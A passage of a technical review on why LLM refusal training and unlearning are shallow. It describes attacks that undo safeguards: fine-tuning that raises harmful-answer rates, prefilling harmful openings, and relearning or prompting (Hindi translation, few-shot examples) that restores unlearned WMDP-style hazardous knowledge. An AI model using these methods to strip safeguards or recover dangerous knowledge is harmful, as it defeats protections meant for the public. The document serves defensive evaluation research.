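Here $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model give to $v$ as the next token. If the base model opens with a refusal 5% of the time and the chat model 95% of the time, and we count only two options, refusing or not, the divergence is 2.65. If the two models give the same probabilities, it is zero. In harmful answers to 330 test requests, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after them.

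The opening of an answer matters so much because base models already continue a refusal sensibly. A Llama-2 base model with no safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests, but to only 2.1% when its answers had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". Conversely, the Llama-2 chat model continued harmfully in 42% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57% when given the first 40.

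A change this shallow is quick to undo. Six training steps on harmful examples raised the chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues did not run the same training on a model that had never been taught the harmful material. But the test requests covered 11 kinds of harm, far too much for the model to have learned in six steps, so most of what it needed must have been in the weights already.

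How shallow refusal training is depends partly on the method. Qi and colleagues trained the chat model on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. The model then continued a harmful opening in only 3–5% of cases, with little loss of general quality. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the order of the training examples made the total suppression of unsafe tokens about three times as strong as a standard method did, and that the effect reached at least 100 tokens into the answer.

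Qi and colleagues' model with deeper refusals held up better when they fine-tuned it on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still break those refusals. They had more success when they penalized changes to the first five tokens during the later fine-tuning, which held harmful answers to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. A company that sells supervised fine-tuning could impose such a penalty, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

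### Harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model for innocent purposes can also weaken its refusals, though the effect varies greatly between models and tasks. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on three ordinary tasks. In the Llama-2 model, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on summarising conversations, to 15.4% after training on database queries, and to 3.3% after training on school mathematics. In a Gemma model of similar size, none of the tasks raised the rate above 3%.

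The problem also affects more recent models. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary, harmless instructions. They compared updating all the weights with using LoRA, a method that takes less compute and trains only a small set of added weights. They also tested the models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

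| Training on harmless data | Harmful requests answered | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |

A model that scores 28% on this exam is close to guessing, though Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild. Training all the weights damaged much more than the refusals. The last row is better evidence because the model kept nearly all its general knowledge and still answered seven times as many harmful requests as before. Qwen2.5-7B was more resistant under LoRA, answering 9.1% of harmful requests after 5,000 examples, but it answered 63.6% after 100 examples when all the weights were trained.

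Other tests also found that harmless training can weaken safety. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on school mathematics substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than harmful data did. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), unsafe compliance in three models that take spoken input rose from single digits to as much as 87% after training on harmless recordings. That figure is close to a worst case, because the recordings were selected for their similarity to harmful content. All these models are small or medium-sized, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether the largest ones behave the same way. The tests also count harmful answers without checking whether they are correct, so they measure the loss of refusals better than dangerous skill.

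Guo and colleagues looked at which next word each layer of the network favoured. After harmless fine-tuning, the signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance grew faster and ended higher. The audio study likewise found that models still detected harm after they had stopped refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that the internal signs of harm become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, when measured at the marker tokens that normally open the model's turn.

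Some of Guo and colleagues' other evidence is weaker than it looks. They copied the last layer's activity from the intact model into the damaged one at the point where the answer begins, which restored 97% of the preference for refusing. However, the last layer's activity almost completely determines the next word, so copying it amounts to copying the answer. They also found that starting the reply with "I'm sorry" cut harmful answers sharply, from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model, and took this as a sign that the safety training had survived. But Qi and colleagues had found a similar drop in base models with no safety training.

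Training on 100 examples was enough to weaken the refusals, and ten examples of refusals were then enough to bring harmful answers back to 0%. After the 5,000-example training, 50 examples of refusals did the same.

### The pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general reason for this fragility. Pretraining uses vastly more text than safety training, and they argue that further training disturbs what a model learned from the smaller dataset far more. They call this "elasticity" and derive it by treating the model as a program that compresses its training data:

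$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

$D_1$ is the pretraining data and $D_2$ is the safety data. $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how poorly the model compresses each dataset, $l$ is the amount of new data relative to $D_2$, and $\Theta$ means "proportional to, within constant factors". If the pretraining data is 10,000 times the size of the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

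Ji and colleagues say the theorem's main weakness is its assumption about how the data is distributed. The theorem also assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together, whereas in practice the model trains on them one after another.

Their experiments are more direct. They saved three successive stages of a model during fine-tuning and trained each stage on answers from an earlier or a later one. In all 27 comparisons, the loss was lower when they trained on the earlier stage's answers, but the gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096, and some of it may only mean that those answers were easier to predict. They also trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safety training started out safest but lost their safety fastest, before the decline levelled off. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with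 more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to single training examples and finds that those furthest from the model's current predictions do most to return it to its earlier behaviour.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated this kind of test on newer models and found that they reverted in both directions. Safety-trained models quickly returned to their starting point when trained on unsafe answers, and models trained to misbehave returned just as readily after a few steps of training on good answers. The length of the first stage of training made no visible difference.

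Models trained on a single refusal template lost their safety faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when the second stage consisted of ordinary instructions. The simplest version of the theory predicts this, because the pull on a safe model grows with the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible next words in a safe answer. That sum is 1 if every refusal starts with the same word and 0.1 if ten openings are equally likely.

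Huang and colleagues then repeated the safety training on models whose safety scores had fallen back to about the original level. The longer the first round had been, the faster the second one worked. This is much better evidence than the "I'm sorry" test for the claim that later fine-tuning suppresses safety training without erasing it. It also means that a model trained to misbehave and then corrected can start misbehaving again after very little further training.

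### Fast suppression, slow loss

In the studies discussed so far, longer safety training either sped up its reversal or made no difference. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, followed fine-tuning for much longer and found that longer training slowed the reversal.

The main model learned an artificial grammar in which one symbol expands into two, each of those into two more, and so on for four levels, producing a string of 16 tokens. In pretraining, every symbol had six possible expansions. The fine-tuning data used only three of them, with no penalty for the other three. The model soon stopped producing these deleted expansions, first at the bottom level and last at the top. But internally it still represented deleted and permitted expansions as equivalent, and it could use deleted expansions that appeared in its input. This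 began to break down only after orders of magnitude more training.

Luo and colleagues explain the difference by how the weights move. With the Adam optimiser, each training step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$. If the steps all point the same way, the weight has moved about $\eta t$ after $t$ steps. If their directions are random, it has moved only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to cover a distance $d$ is therefore

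$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2$$

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth should make a steady change take 10 times as many steps and a random drift 100 times as many. Over a tenfold range of learning rates, the suppression of behaviour scaled like a steady change and the loss of understanding scaled like a random drift. In another run, Luo and colleagues changed the training objective so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already improbable. The loss of understanding continued at the same pace, so further suppression was not the cause. Adding a pull towards the pretrained weights delayed or prevented this loss.

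They then retrained the model on the full grammar from different points in the fine-tuning. At every level, relearning took longer after more fine-tuning. This slowdown began while the model's understanding was still intact, because the fine-tuning kept making the deleted expansions less probable, and the retraining had to undo that first.

Luo and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned model with an untrained network. When retraining began after the model had lost the behaviour but not the understanding, the upper three levels returned faster than the untrained network learned them. The bottom level returned more slowly. The untrained network learns that level's simple pairs in very few steps and has no suppression to undo. After the longest fine-tuning, the top level still returned faster than in the untrained network, but the other three returned more slowly.

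These retraining results come from a single run. The untrained network is also easier to outperform than a model never taught the deleted expansions, which would already know the three permitted ones. Some of the fine-tuned model's lead at the upper levels may come from knowing the permitted expansions rather than from any memory of the deleted ones.

A second experiment has the proper control, a model that had only ever seen English. Luo and colleagues trained a small language model on English and French, fine-tuned it on English alone, and then retrained it on both. The model stopped writing French in well under 100 steps of fine-tuning. It recovered its French almost at once if retraining began after 100 steps, but after 1,000 steps or more it relearned French nearly as slowly as the control. By the measure used here, ordinary fine-tuning had nearly destroyed the model's French in a hundredth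 of the steps that pretraining took. Luo and colleagues report consistent results when they fine-tuned the model on French alone and it lost English instead.

It is less clear how far this applies to large models. The bilingual model had 34 million weights, and each fine-tuning condition was run only once. In two larger code-writing models, Luo and colleagues saw the two separate timescales only in some cases. They suggest that when other researchers have recovered a model's lost abilities, the model was in the interval between the two timescales. That would also explain the results on shorter safety training, which probably stopped before the slow loss began.

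Prolonging refusal training would be a poor way to destroy a dangerous skill. The random drift it causes isn't aimed at that skill, so it would probably also erode any other ability that the training data doesn't exercise. A developer could protect those abilities by adding ordinary chemistry or programming to the data, but this could also help preserve the dangerous skills that depend on them.

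## Unlearning: how it works and what fine-tuning brings back

Unlike refusal training, unlearning targets the knowledge itself. The developer collects a forget set of text about the unwanted subject and a retain set of other text, then trains the model to do worse on the forget set while maintaining its performance on the retain set. The methods differ mainly in what counts as doing worse on the forget set.

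### The main objectives

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by raising the model's loss on the forget set. Developers usually add a term that protects the retain set and call the result gradient difference:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The two terms on the right are the model's ordinary prediction losses, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain set. Training lowers the total, so it raises the forget loss. The first term has no lower limit, so training keeps raising the forget loss long after the model has stopped producing the text. When the probability of a forget-set token falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the term drops from −0.69 to −4.6, and at a probability of 0.0001 it reaches −9.2.

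Doshi and Stickland (2024) show in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* how much damage this can do. When they used LLMU, a method that combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's output on the retain set, one model's perplexity on ordinary web text rose from 7.9 to 2.1 billion. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so guessing uniformly from this model's vocabulary would give a perplexity of only about 32,000.

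Negative preference optimisation (NPO) avoids the problem by weakening the push as the text becomes less probable:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(x)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ are the probabilities of a forget-set text under the current and original models, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how fast the push fades. With $\beta = 1$, the push falls to 18% of its starting strength once the text is a tenth as probable as it was originally.

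Entropy maximisation trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about forget-set text. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the next token:

$$\mathcal{L} = -H_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}, \qquad H = -\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, $H$ peaks at $\ln 32{,}000 \approx 10.4$, when every token is equally likely. This objective therefore stops at a model that picks tokens at random whenever the subject comes up.

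Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes what happens inside the network. A model processes text in layers, each of which turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU trains the model so that forget-set text produces meaningless activations at a chosen layer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \sum_{t \in \text{forget}} \lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha \sum_{t \in \text{retain}} \lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2$$

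$h(t)$ is the activation for token $t$, $h_0(t)$ is its value in the original model, $u$ is a random direction and $c$ sets its length. The first term pulls the activations for all forget-set tokens towards the same arbitrary point, so later layers receive little usable information. The second keeps activations on other text close to their original values. RMU usually trains only a few layers, so most of the weights don't change.

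Circuit breaking also redirects activations but has no random target. It trains the model until its activations on forget-set text are at right angles to the original ones. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give the loss for a close relative called MLP Breaking, which acts on the parts of the network where much factual knowledge seems to be stored:

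$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \in \text{forget}} \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\langle h(t),\, h_0(t)\rangle}{\lVert h_0(t)\rVert^2}\right)$$

The fraction is 1 if the activations haven't changed and 0 if they are at right angles to the originals.

All these objectives measure the model's outputs or activations on forget-set text. A model could reach a very low loss on any of them by learning to recognise the subject and respond badly, even though its old knowledge is still in the weights.

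### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger designed a relearning test whose training data should not reveal the answers. They take facts that don't help a model guess one another and randomly divide them into two groups, T and V. The developer applies unlearning to both groups, then the tester trains the model on T and asks it about V. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help a model guess the year Pac-Man came out. If the model gets the Pac-Man question right after such training, the answer was probably still in its weights after unlearning.

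Their main model was Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. They tested it on three sets of facts it had learned in pretraining: the dates of twentieth-century events, questions from the MMLU exam, and questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice collection that stands in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Deeb and Roger removed WMDP questions that tested skills or overlapped with others, leaving 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. They used five splits of 157 questions, with four (628 questions) in T and one in V.

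They tried gradient difference, RMU, and training on false versions of each fact. In the main results, unlearning could cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on the retain set. The unlearning data stated the facts in plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. For each unlearned model, Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates and reported the best accuracy on V, averaged over two choices of V. They then compared it with the original model after the same retraining:

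$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

For pretrained facts, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This measure somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing among four options already scores 25%. If the original model gets 60% of V right and the unlearned model gets 52.8%, the recovery rate is 88%, but the unlearned model has regained only 79% of the original's lead over guessing, which would still be most of the knowledge.

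Stronger unlearning did not help much. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model scored only 25% on the retain set, and training on T still brought back most of the event dates. They also fine-tuned a model treated with RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning harder. After a longer search for good training settings, its accuracy matched that of the fine-tuned original model.

To check that the test could find well-hidden facts, the researchers built a model that they knew still contained them. They taught it invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze that half and unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half. The model had to keep other birthdays of the same kind, so it couldn't just stop answering questions about birthdays. Its accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, but training on T quickly raised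 it to 83%.

A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one. Deeb and Roger expect that if unlearning hid each fact in a separate part of the network, training on T might uncover T and leave V hidden. The test therefore can't prove that a fact is gone. It also requires many training runs for each result.

Xiao and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on Llama-3.1-8B with newer unlearning methods. The original model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions and 65.1% on MMLU.

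| Method | Cybersecurity, after unlearning | After training on T | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

RMU and plain MLP Breaking failed just as the earlier methods had. CIR and MCU are additions that change where in the network's activity the unlearning takes effect. With both, the model recovered only 5.7 points and lost almost none of its general knowledge.

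Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by how activations vary from one piece of text to another. They vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along the many others. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes activations along the high-variance directions, and retraining often reverses more than 90% of that change. In their simplified theory, the share reversed along direction $k$ is

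$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T_r$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. CIR and MCU concentrate the unlearning on low-variance directions. Similarly, *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that resistance to relearning depends on which weights unlearning moves, not only on how far it moves them.

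The theory also suggests that the knowledge may only be slow to return, so 31.6% does not prove that it was destroyed. Xiao and colleagues argue that retraining could never fully restore the low-variance directions, because the corrections from different examples cancel out, but this argument too rests on the simplified theory.

### How the way a fact was learned affects its removal

Deeb and Roger found one exception to the high recovery rates. They fine-tuned the model on random names paired with random birth years, then unlearned this information. The birth years came back as readily as pretrained facts after RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference or training on false answers.

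The birthdays also allowed a proper control, a model that had never seen any of them. After training on T, it scored at most 31.2% on V. If the original model knew nearly every birthday, the control's "recovery rate" would be about 31%, so a rate below 35% means little or no recovery. On this evidence, two rather crude methods did remove facts that the model had learned by fine-tuning.

The result is fragile, however. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and training on T did recover the forgotten facts. Deeb and Roger found the duplicates after a reviewer's question, and once they replaced them, training on T no longer recovered the facts. They had only one dataset of this kind and left open how general the exception is. They tentatively suggest that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, as in the wrapper experiments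 of Jain and colleagues.

Later work supports the idea that fine-tuned facts are easier to unlearn. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied two models that take both images and text. They compared real faces and landmarks, which the models had learned in pretraining, with invented ones added by fine-tuning. Under the same unlearning settings, accuracy on the invented ones fell sharply within the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the real ones fell much more slowly.

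Part of the reason is simple. If a model learned a fact by fine-tuning, a set of weights without that fact but with everything from pretraining has already existed, and unlearning only has to find its way back. No such earlier version exists for a pretrained fact. Chew and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that removing pretrained knowledge must then cost the model some other knowledge:

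$$\text{loss of other knowledge} \;\ge\; \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K} \;>\; 0$$

Here $\gamma$ is how far the model's score on the unwanted knowledge has to fall, and $\mu$, $K$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are constants. The first term grows with the square of $\gamma$, so thorough forgetting is disproportionately harder than partial forgetting. The experiments measure how fast models forget but don't test whether the knowledge can return.

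The wording of the training text also affects how easily a model can unlearn facts. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught several models the same invented biographical facts in different forms, then tried to unlearn some of them. When only the facts to be forgotten had appeared in three wordings instead of one, they were harder to remove without losing others. Removal was easier when only the facts to be kept had appeared in three wordings. It was also easier when all the facts had appeared in three wordings, perhaps because varied wording leads a model to store its knowledge in a more orderly way.

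Mixing facts together had a larger effect. Wu and colleagues scored each unlearning attempt on a scale where 0.5 means the model loses wanted and unwanted facts at about the same rate. Attempts scored around 0.6 or higher when the model had learned the facts one at a time. When each training passage mixed facts to be forgotten with facts to be kept, most attempts scored close to 0.5. Scores improved when the developer unlearned whole passages or when each fact had its own sentence.

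Real training text looks much more like the mixed passages. A textbook chapter on viruses contains facts useful to doctors and facts useful to attackers, often in the same sentence. Wu and colleagues studied only fine-tuned facts and measured forgetting without trying to reverse it, but their results and those of Chew and colleagues support the same conclusion. Many unlearning benchmarks use invented people who appeared only in the model's fine-tuning data, so success on them is weak evidence that a method would remove hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining.

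### Recovery from loosely related and unrelated text

The training data in Deeb and Roger's test came from the forget set, but other researchers have restored unlearned knowledge by training on text much less related to it.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, show how this can happen with a deliberately simple example. They trained a model to memorise strings of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" occurred several times. They then made the model unlearn strings containing this pair until it no longer produced the pair at all. When they retrained the model on strings that stopped at "Anthony", it started to follow "Anthony" with "Mark" again, although "Mark" appeared nowhere in the retraining data.

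The unlearning objective had made each name less probable without breaking the link between them. The more often the pair had occurred in the original strings, the stronger the link and the more easily it came back. After 17 retraining steps, the model produced the pair in every test if it had occurred seven times, in 23% of tests if it had occurred three times, and never if it had occurred once. Less relevant retraining text worked less well. A list of women's names brought the pair back in 20% of tests, and gibberish in 9%.

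Hu and colleagues found the same effect with more natural text. They made a model unlearn passages about Harry Potter, then retrained it on passages that never contained the words "Hermione" or "Granger", and the model could again name Hermione Granger. In a similar test with invented authors, the model recovered the titles of books that the retraining data left out. Recovery succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning but became harder with more unlearning. Success with the book titles declined after about 40 retraining steps.

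For hazardous knowledge, researchers wrote short paragraphs of general background from public articles, checked that these contained no direct answers to the test questions, and used them to retrain unlearned models. A second language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. In one set of experiments, the original model scored 5.92, three unlearned versions scored between 1 and 1.67, and after retraining all three scored between 5.08 and 5.2. The grade reflects how relevant and useful an answer looks, not whether it is correct.

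Doshi and Stickland unlearned biology or the WMDP topics from two chat models, then trained the models for 1,000 steps on general web text with no chosen subject. These are the results for the Llama 3 model on multiple-choice questions.

| Questions | Original | Method | After unlearning | After web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General biology | 69.6% | LLMU | 11.7% | 71.3% |
| | | RMU | 13.6% | 69.5% |
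| WMDP biology | 71.0% | LLMU | 3.0% | 72.7% |
| | | RMU | 10.8% | 72.0% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 46.6% | LLMU | 1.0% | 47.1% |
| | | RMU | 6.0% | 46.8% |

In most cases, 100 steps were enough for full recovery. The scores after unlearning are far below the 25% expected from guessing, which means the models often failed to choose an option. When the LLMU model did answer a WMDP biology question, it was right 59.4% of the time, compared with 29.6% for the RMU model, so RMU had disrupted more than the tendency to answer. Further training restored the knowledge in both models.

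Even changing the prompt recovered some of the removed capability. When Doshi and Stickland translated the WMDP biology questions into Hindi, the LLMU model's score rose from 3.0% to 37.4%. For other models, the most effective change was to begin the prompt with five answered questions on an unrelated subject, such as law or elementary mathematics.

Very little training may be enough to restore an unlearned capability. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU lowered a model's score on WMDP biology from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five examples from the retain set then raised it to 62.4%.

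How well an unlearning method resists retraining depends on the retraining data. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) measured how much forgotten knowledge came back after fine-tuning on school mathematics and two tests of language understanding. The recovery scores were 0.32 to 0.36 for RMU and 0.53 to 0.70 for NPO. After retraining on the forgotten subject itself, NPO recovered slightly less, with a score of 0.69 against RMU's 0.79. Sharpness-aware minimisation, an addition to NPO, is meant to stop fine-tuning on harmless data from restoring the knowledge, but *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that accuracy on the forget set still rose to 58% in such a model after retraining.

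### Similar topics and similar sentences

*BLUR* (2025), a set of unlearning tests, supports the intuition that text on a forgotten subject revives it best. It took a model that had unlearned Harry Potter and retrained it on three kinds of text: descriptions of Harry Potter, general passages about wizards and magic, and "lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that designers use as a placeholder. Text more closely related to Harry Potter brought back more of what the model had unlearned.

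Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that this ranking was partly an artefact. The sets of retraining text differed in size, and each model had made one pass through its set, so some models had received more training. When they gave every model the same number of steps and recorded its highest score along the way, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For Harry Potter, the placeholder Latin worked about as well as the other two sets.

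They propose that similar sentence structure matters more than a similar topic, and tested this on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model that had learned all of it unlearned ten of the authors. The test was whether it could again give their full names. Some retraining data asked other things about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The rest asked for full names in the same wording but about different authors. Yoon and colleagues measured similarity with

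$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other, and $|s|$ is a sentence's length in characters. "Born in 1975" and "born in 1980" differ in two characters out of twelve, or three if one counts the capital letter, so their similarity is 0.75 to 0.83. The questions about other authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors.

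Retraining on the questions about other authors consistently brought back more names under all three unlearning methods that Yoon and colleagues tried. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the same authors recovered nothing, while retraining on similar sentences restored names within a few updates.

This happened because unlearning had suppressed the wrong words. The answers that gave the authors' full names began with nearly the same phrase, such as "The full name of the author is". Because the phrase recurred across answers, unlearning lowered its probability much more than that of the names. Any later training that made the phrase likely again could therefore bring back the names. This resembles the shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues found, where training had mostly changed how an answer begins.

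Yoon and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning. The questions' average similarity to the retraining questions fell to 0.22, and unlearning now suppressed names and stock phrases about equally. After 50 steps of this unlearning, retraining on similar sentences recovered no names. They also report that training a model to refuse the questions left the names far easier to recover than unlearning did.

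The evidence that sentence structure is the cause is strong for TOFU, whose questions are unusually uniform, but weaker for ordinary text. In the *BLUR* data, the three kinds of Harry Potter text had similarities of 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18 to the test questions. Differences this small are consistent with the three working equally well, but they can't show that structure was the cause. Hu and colleagues' experiment with first names also suggests that shared content has some effect of its own. English text ending in "Anthony" always revived the pair, while Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did so in only 9% of tests.

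Both TOFU experiments also limit Deeb and Roger's exception. These models had learned about the invented authors only from fine-tuning, and gradient ascent had suppressed those facts, but the facts came back when the unlearning had been light or the retraining sentences were similar enough. Fine-tuned facts are easier to remove, but a model may still contain them after it stops outputting them.

### When a test teaches the answers

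Feng and colleagues used Phi-1.5 to show that a relearning test can re-teach the knowledge it seems to uncover. This small language model predates TOFU, so it could not have known the invented authors. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of the 200 authors, trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions, and tested it on others. Its accuracy improved significantly.

Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to spurious correlations in the training data, patterns in the questions that help a model pick the right option even if it doesn't store the fact. Each author has ten questions, so some of the improvement could also come from training on other facts about the same author, unless the split kept each author's questions together.

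They raise a similar doubt about prompts. One common attack searches for a string of 100 tokens that makes an unlearned model answer correctly when placed before each question. Such a string can hold about 1,500 bits, and the correct answers to 55% of the WMDP biology questions amount to about 1,430 bits, so in principle the string could contain them. But the search had used fewer than ten questions, so the string is unlikely to have held answers to hundreds of others.

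They also found that results depend on the form of the question. A tester can check which letter, A to D, the model gives the highest probability, or compare the probabilities it gives to the full text of each answer. After retraining, unlearned models often regained their original accuracy on WMDP biology when choosing letters but not when scored on the text, especially if they had been unlearned with NPO. Relearning also tended to need fewer examples when those examples had the same format as the unlearning data. Hu and colleagues had seen something similar with RMU, where retraining easily restored multiple-choice answers but not the ability to complete sentences.

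The re-teaching objection is strongest against tests that draw training and test questions from one uniform source and have no control model that was never taught the material. It also weakens Hu and colleagues' result on hazardous knowledge. The retraining paragraphs covered subjects close to some of the test questions, so a model that had never known the answers might also have scored higher for relevance after training on them.

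This objection is much weaker where the answer is hard to guess. A model could not work out an invented person's exact full name, or the title of a book it had never seen, from patterns in questions about other authors. Re-teaching also doesn't easily explain Doshi and Stickland's results. In 11 of their 12 comparisons, training on general web text brought accuracy to within two percentage points of the original model's score. If the web text had taught the models biology from scratch, there would be no reason for the scores to end up so close to their old levels, often within 100 steps. The five retain-set examples in Łucki and colleagues' experiment could hardly have taught a model a third of a biology exam either.

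Deeb and Roger's T and V design is most reliable for the random birthdays, where the facts are independent by construction and the never-taught model reached only 31.2%. The 88% figure for pretrained facts is less secure, because they had no model that had never learned those facts. People wrote many of those questions, and training on T might teach a model patterns that help it answer V. Suppose those patterns alone gave a score of 45%, the original model scored 60%, and the unlearned model scored 53% after training on T. The recovery rate would still be 88%, but the unlearned model would have recovered only about half of the knowledge that the patterns can't explain.

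Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that the patterns add far less than that. After training on cybersecurity questions of the same kind, their most resistant model still scored only 31.6% on V, although its general knowledge was almost intact. If the unlearning had not also stopped the model from learning such patterns, they can have added only a few points to the 25% expected from guessing, and the RMU model's 54.6% must have come mostly from knowledge that had survived.

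Skills need a different control, and Lee and colleagues used models that had never learned the skill. They unlearned Korean, and separately multiplication and division, from small models with gradient difference, entropy maximisation and RMU, then trained both kinds of model on the skill. All the unlearned models relearned it quickly. Both kinds received the same training, so that training can't account for the difference in how quickly they learned.

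Dependence on question format is harder to dismiss, but it affects what recovery means more than whether it occurred. If a model reliably picks the right year for an event and could not have worked out the date, it must hold some information about that year, even if it can't write the year unprompted. Multiple-choice tests can therefore show that unlearning failed to remove a fact. They are much weaker evidence that an attacker could get useful instructions from the model, because it would have to produce those in full, without four options to choose from.

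An unlearning method may also look resistant to recovery only because the tester retrained or questioned the model in the wrong format. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tested unlearned models with direct, indirect and reversed questions and counted the worst result. Every method it compared left more of the targeted knowledge in place than an earlier, narrower test had indicated.

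## Traces of unlearned knowledge inside the network

A relearning test always leaves some doubt about whether the model still had the knowledge or learned it from the test's training data. Researchers can avoid this doubt by looking for the knowledge without training the model. They can round its weights, alter its activations while it runs, or examine its weights directly. If the model then gives answers it had stopped giving, and nothing in the procedure contained those answers, they must already have been in its weights.

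### Rounding the weights

Developers often compress a finished model by quantization, which stores each weight at lower precision so that the model takes up less memory. A common method rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

$N$ is the number of bits per weight, and $\max|w|$ is the size of the largest weight in a block. If $\max|w|$ is 200, the step between rounded values is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 5. At 4 bits, both values round to 0, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to 3.1 and 4.7, so most of the change remains.

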